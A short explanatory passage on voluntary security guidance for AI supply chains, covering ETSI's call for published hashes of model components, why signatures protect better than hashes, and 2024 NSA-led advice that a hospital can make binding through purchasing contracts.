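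The baseline security requirements for AI from ETSI, a European standards body, are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. They call for developers who share model components to publish cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check the files. A hash offers weaker protection than a signature, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

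Government guidance on AI supply chains is also voluntary. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in allied countries recommended that organizations deploying AI systems use digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each artifact. The hospital can make this binding on its suppliers by requiring signed models in its purchasing contracts.
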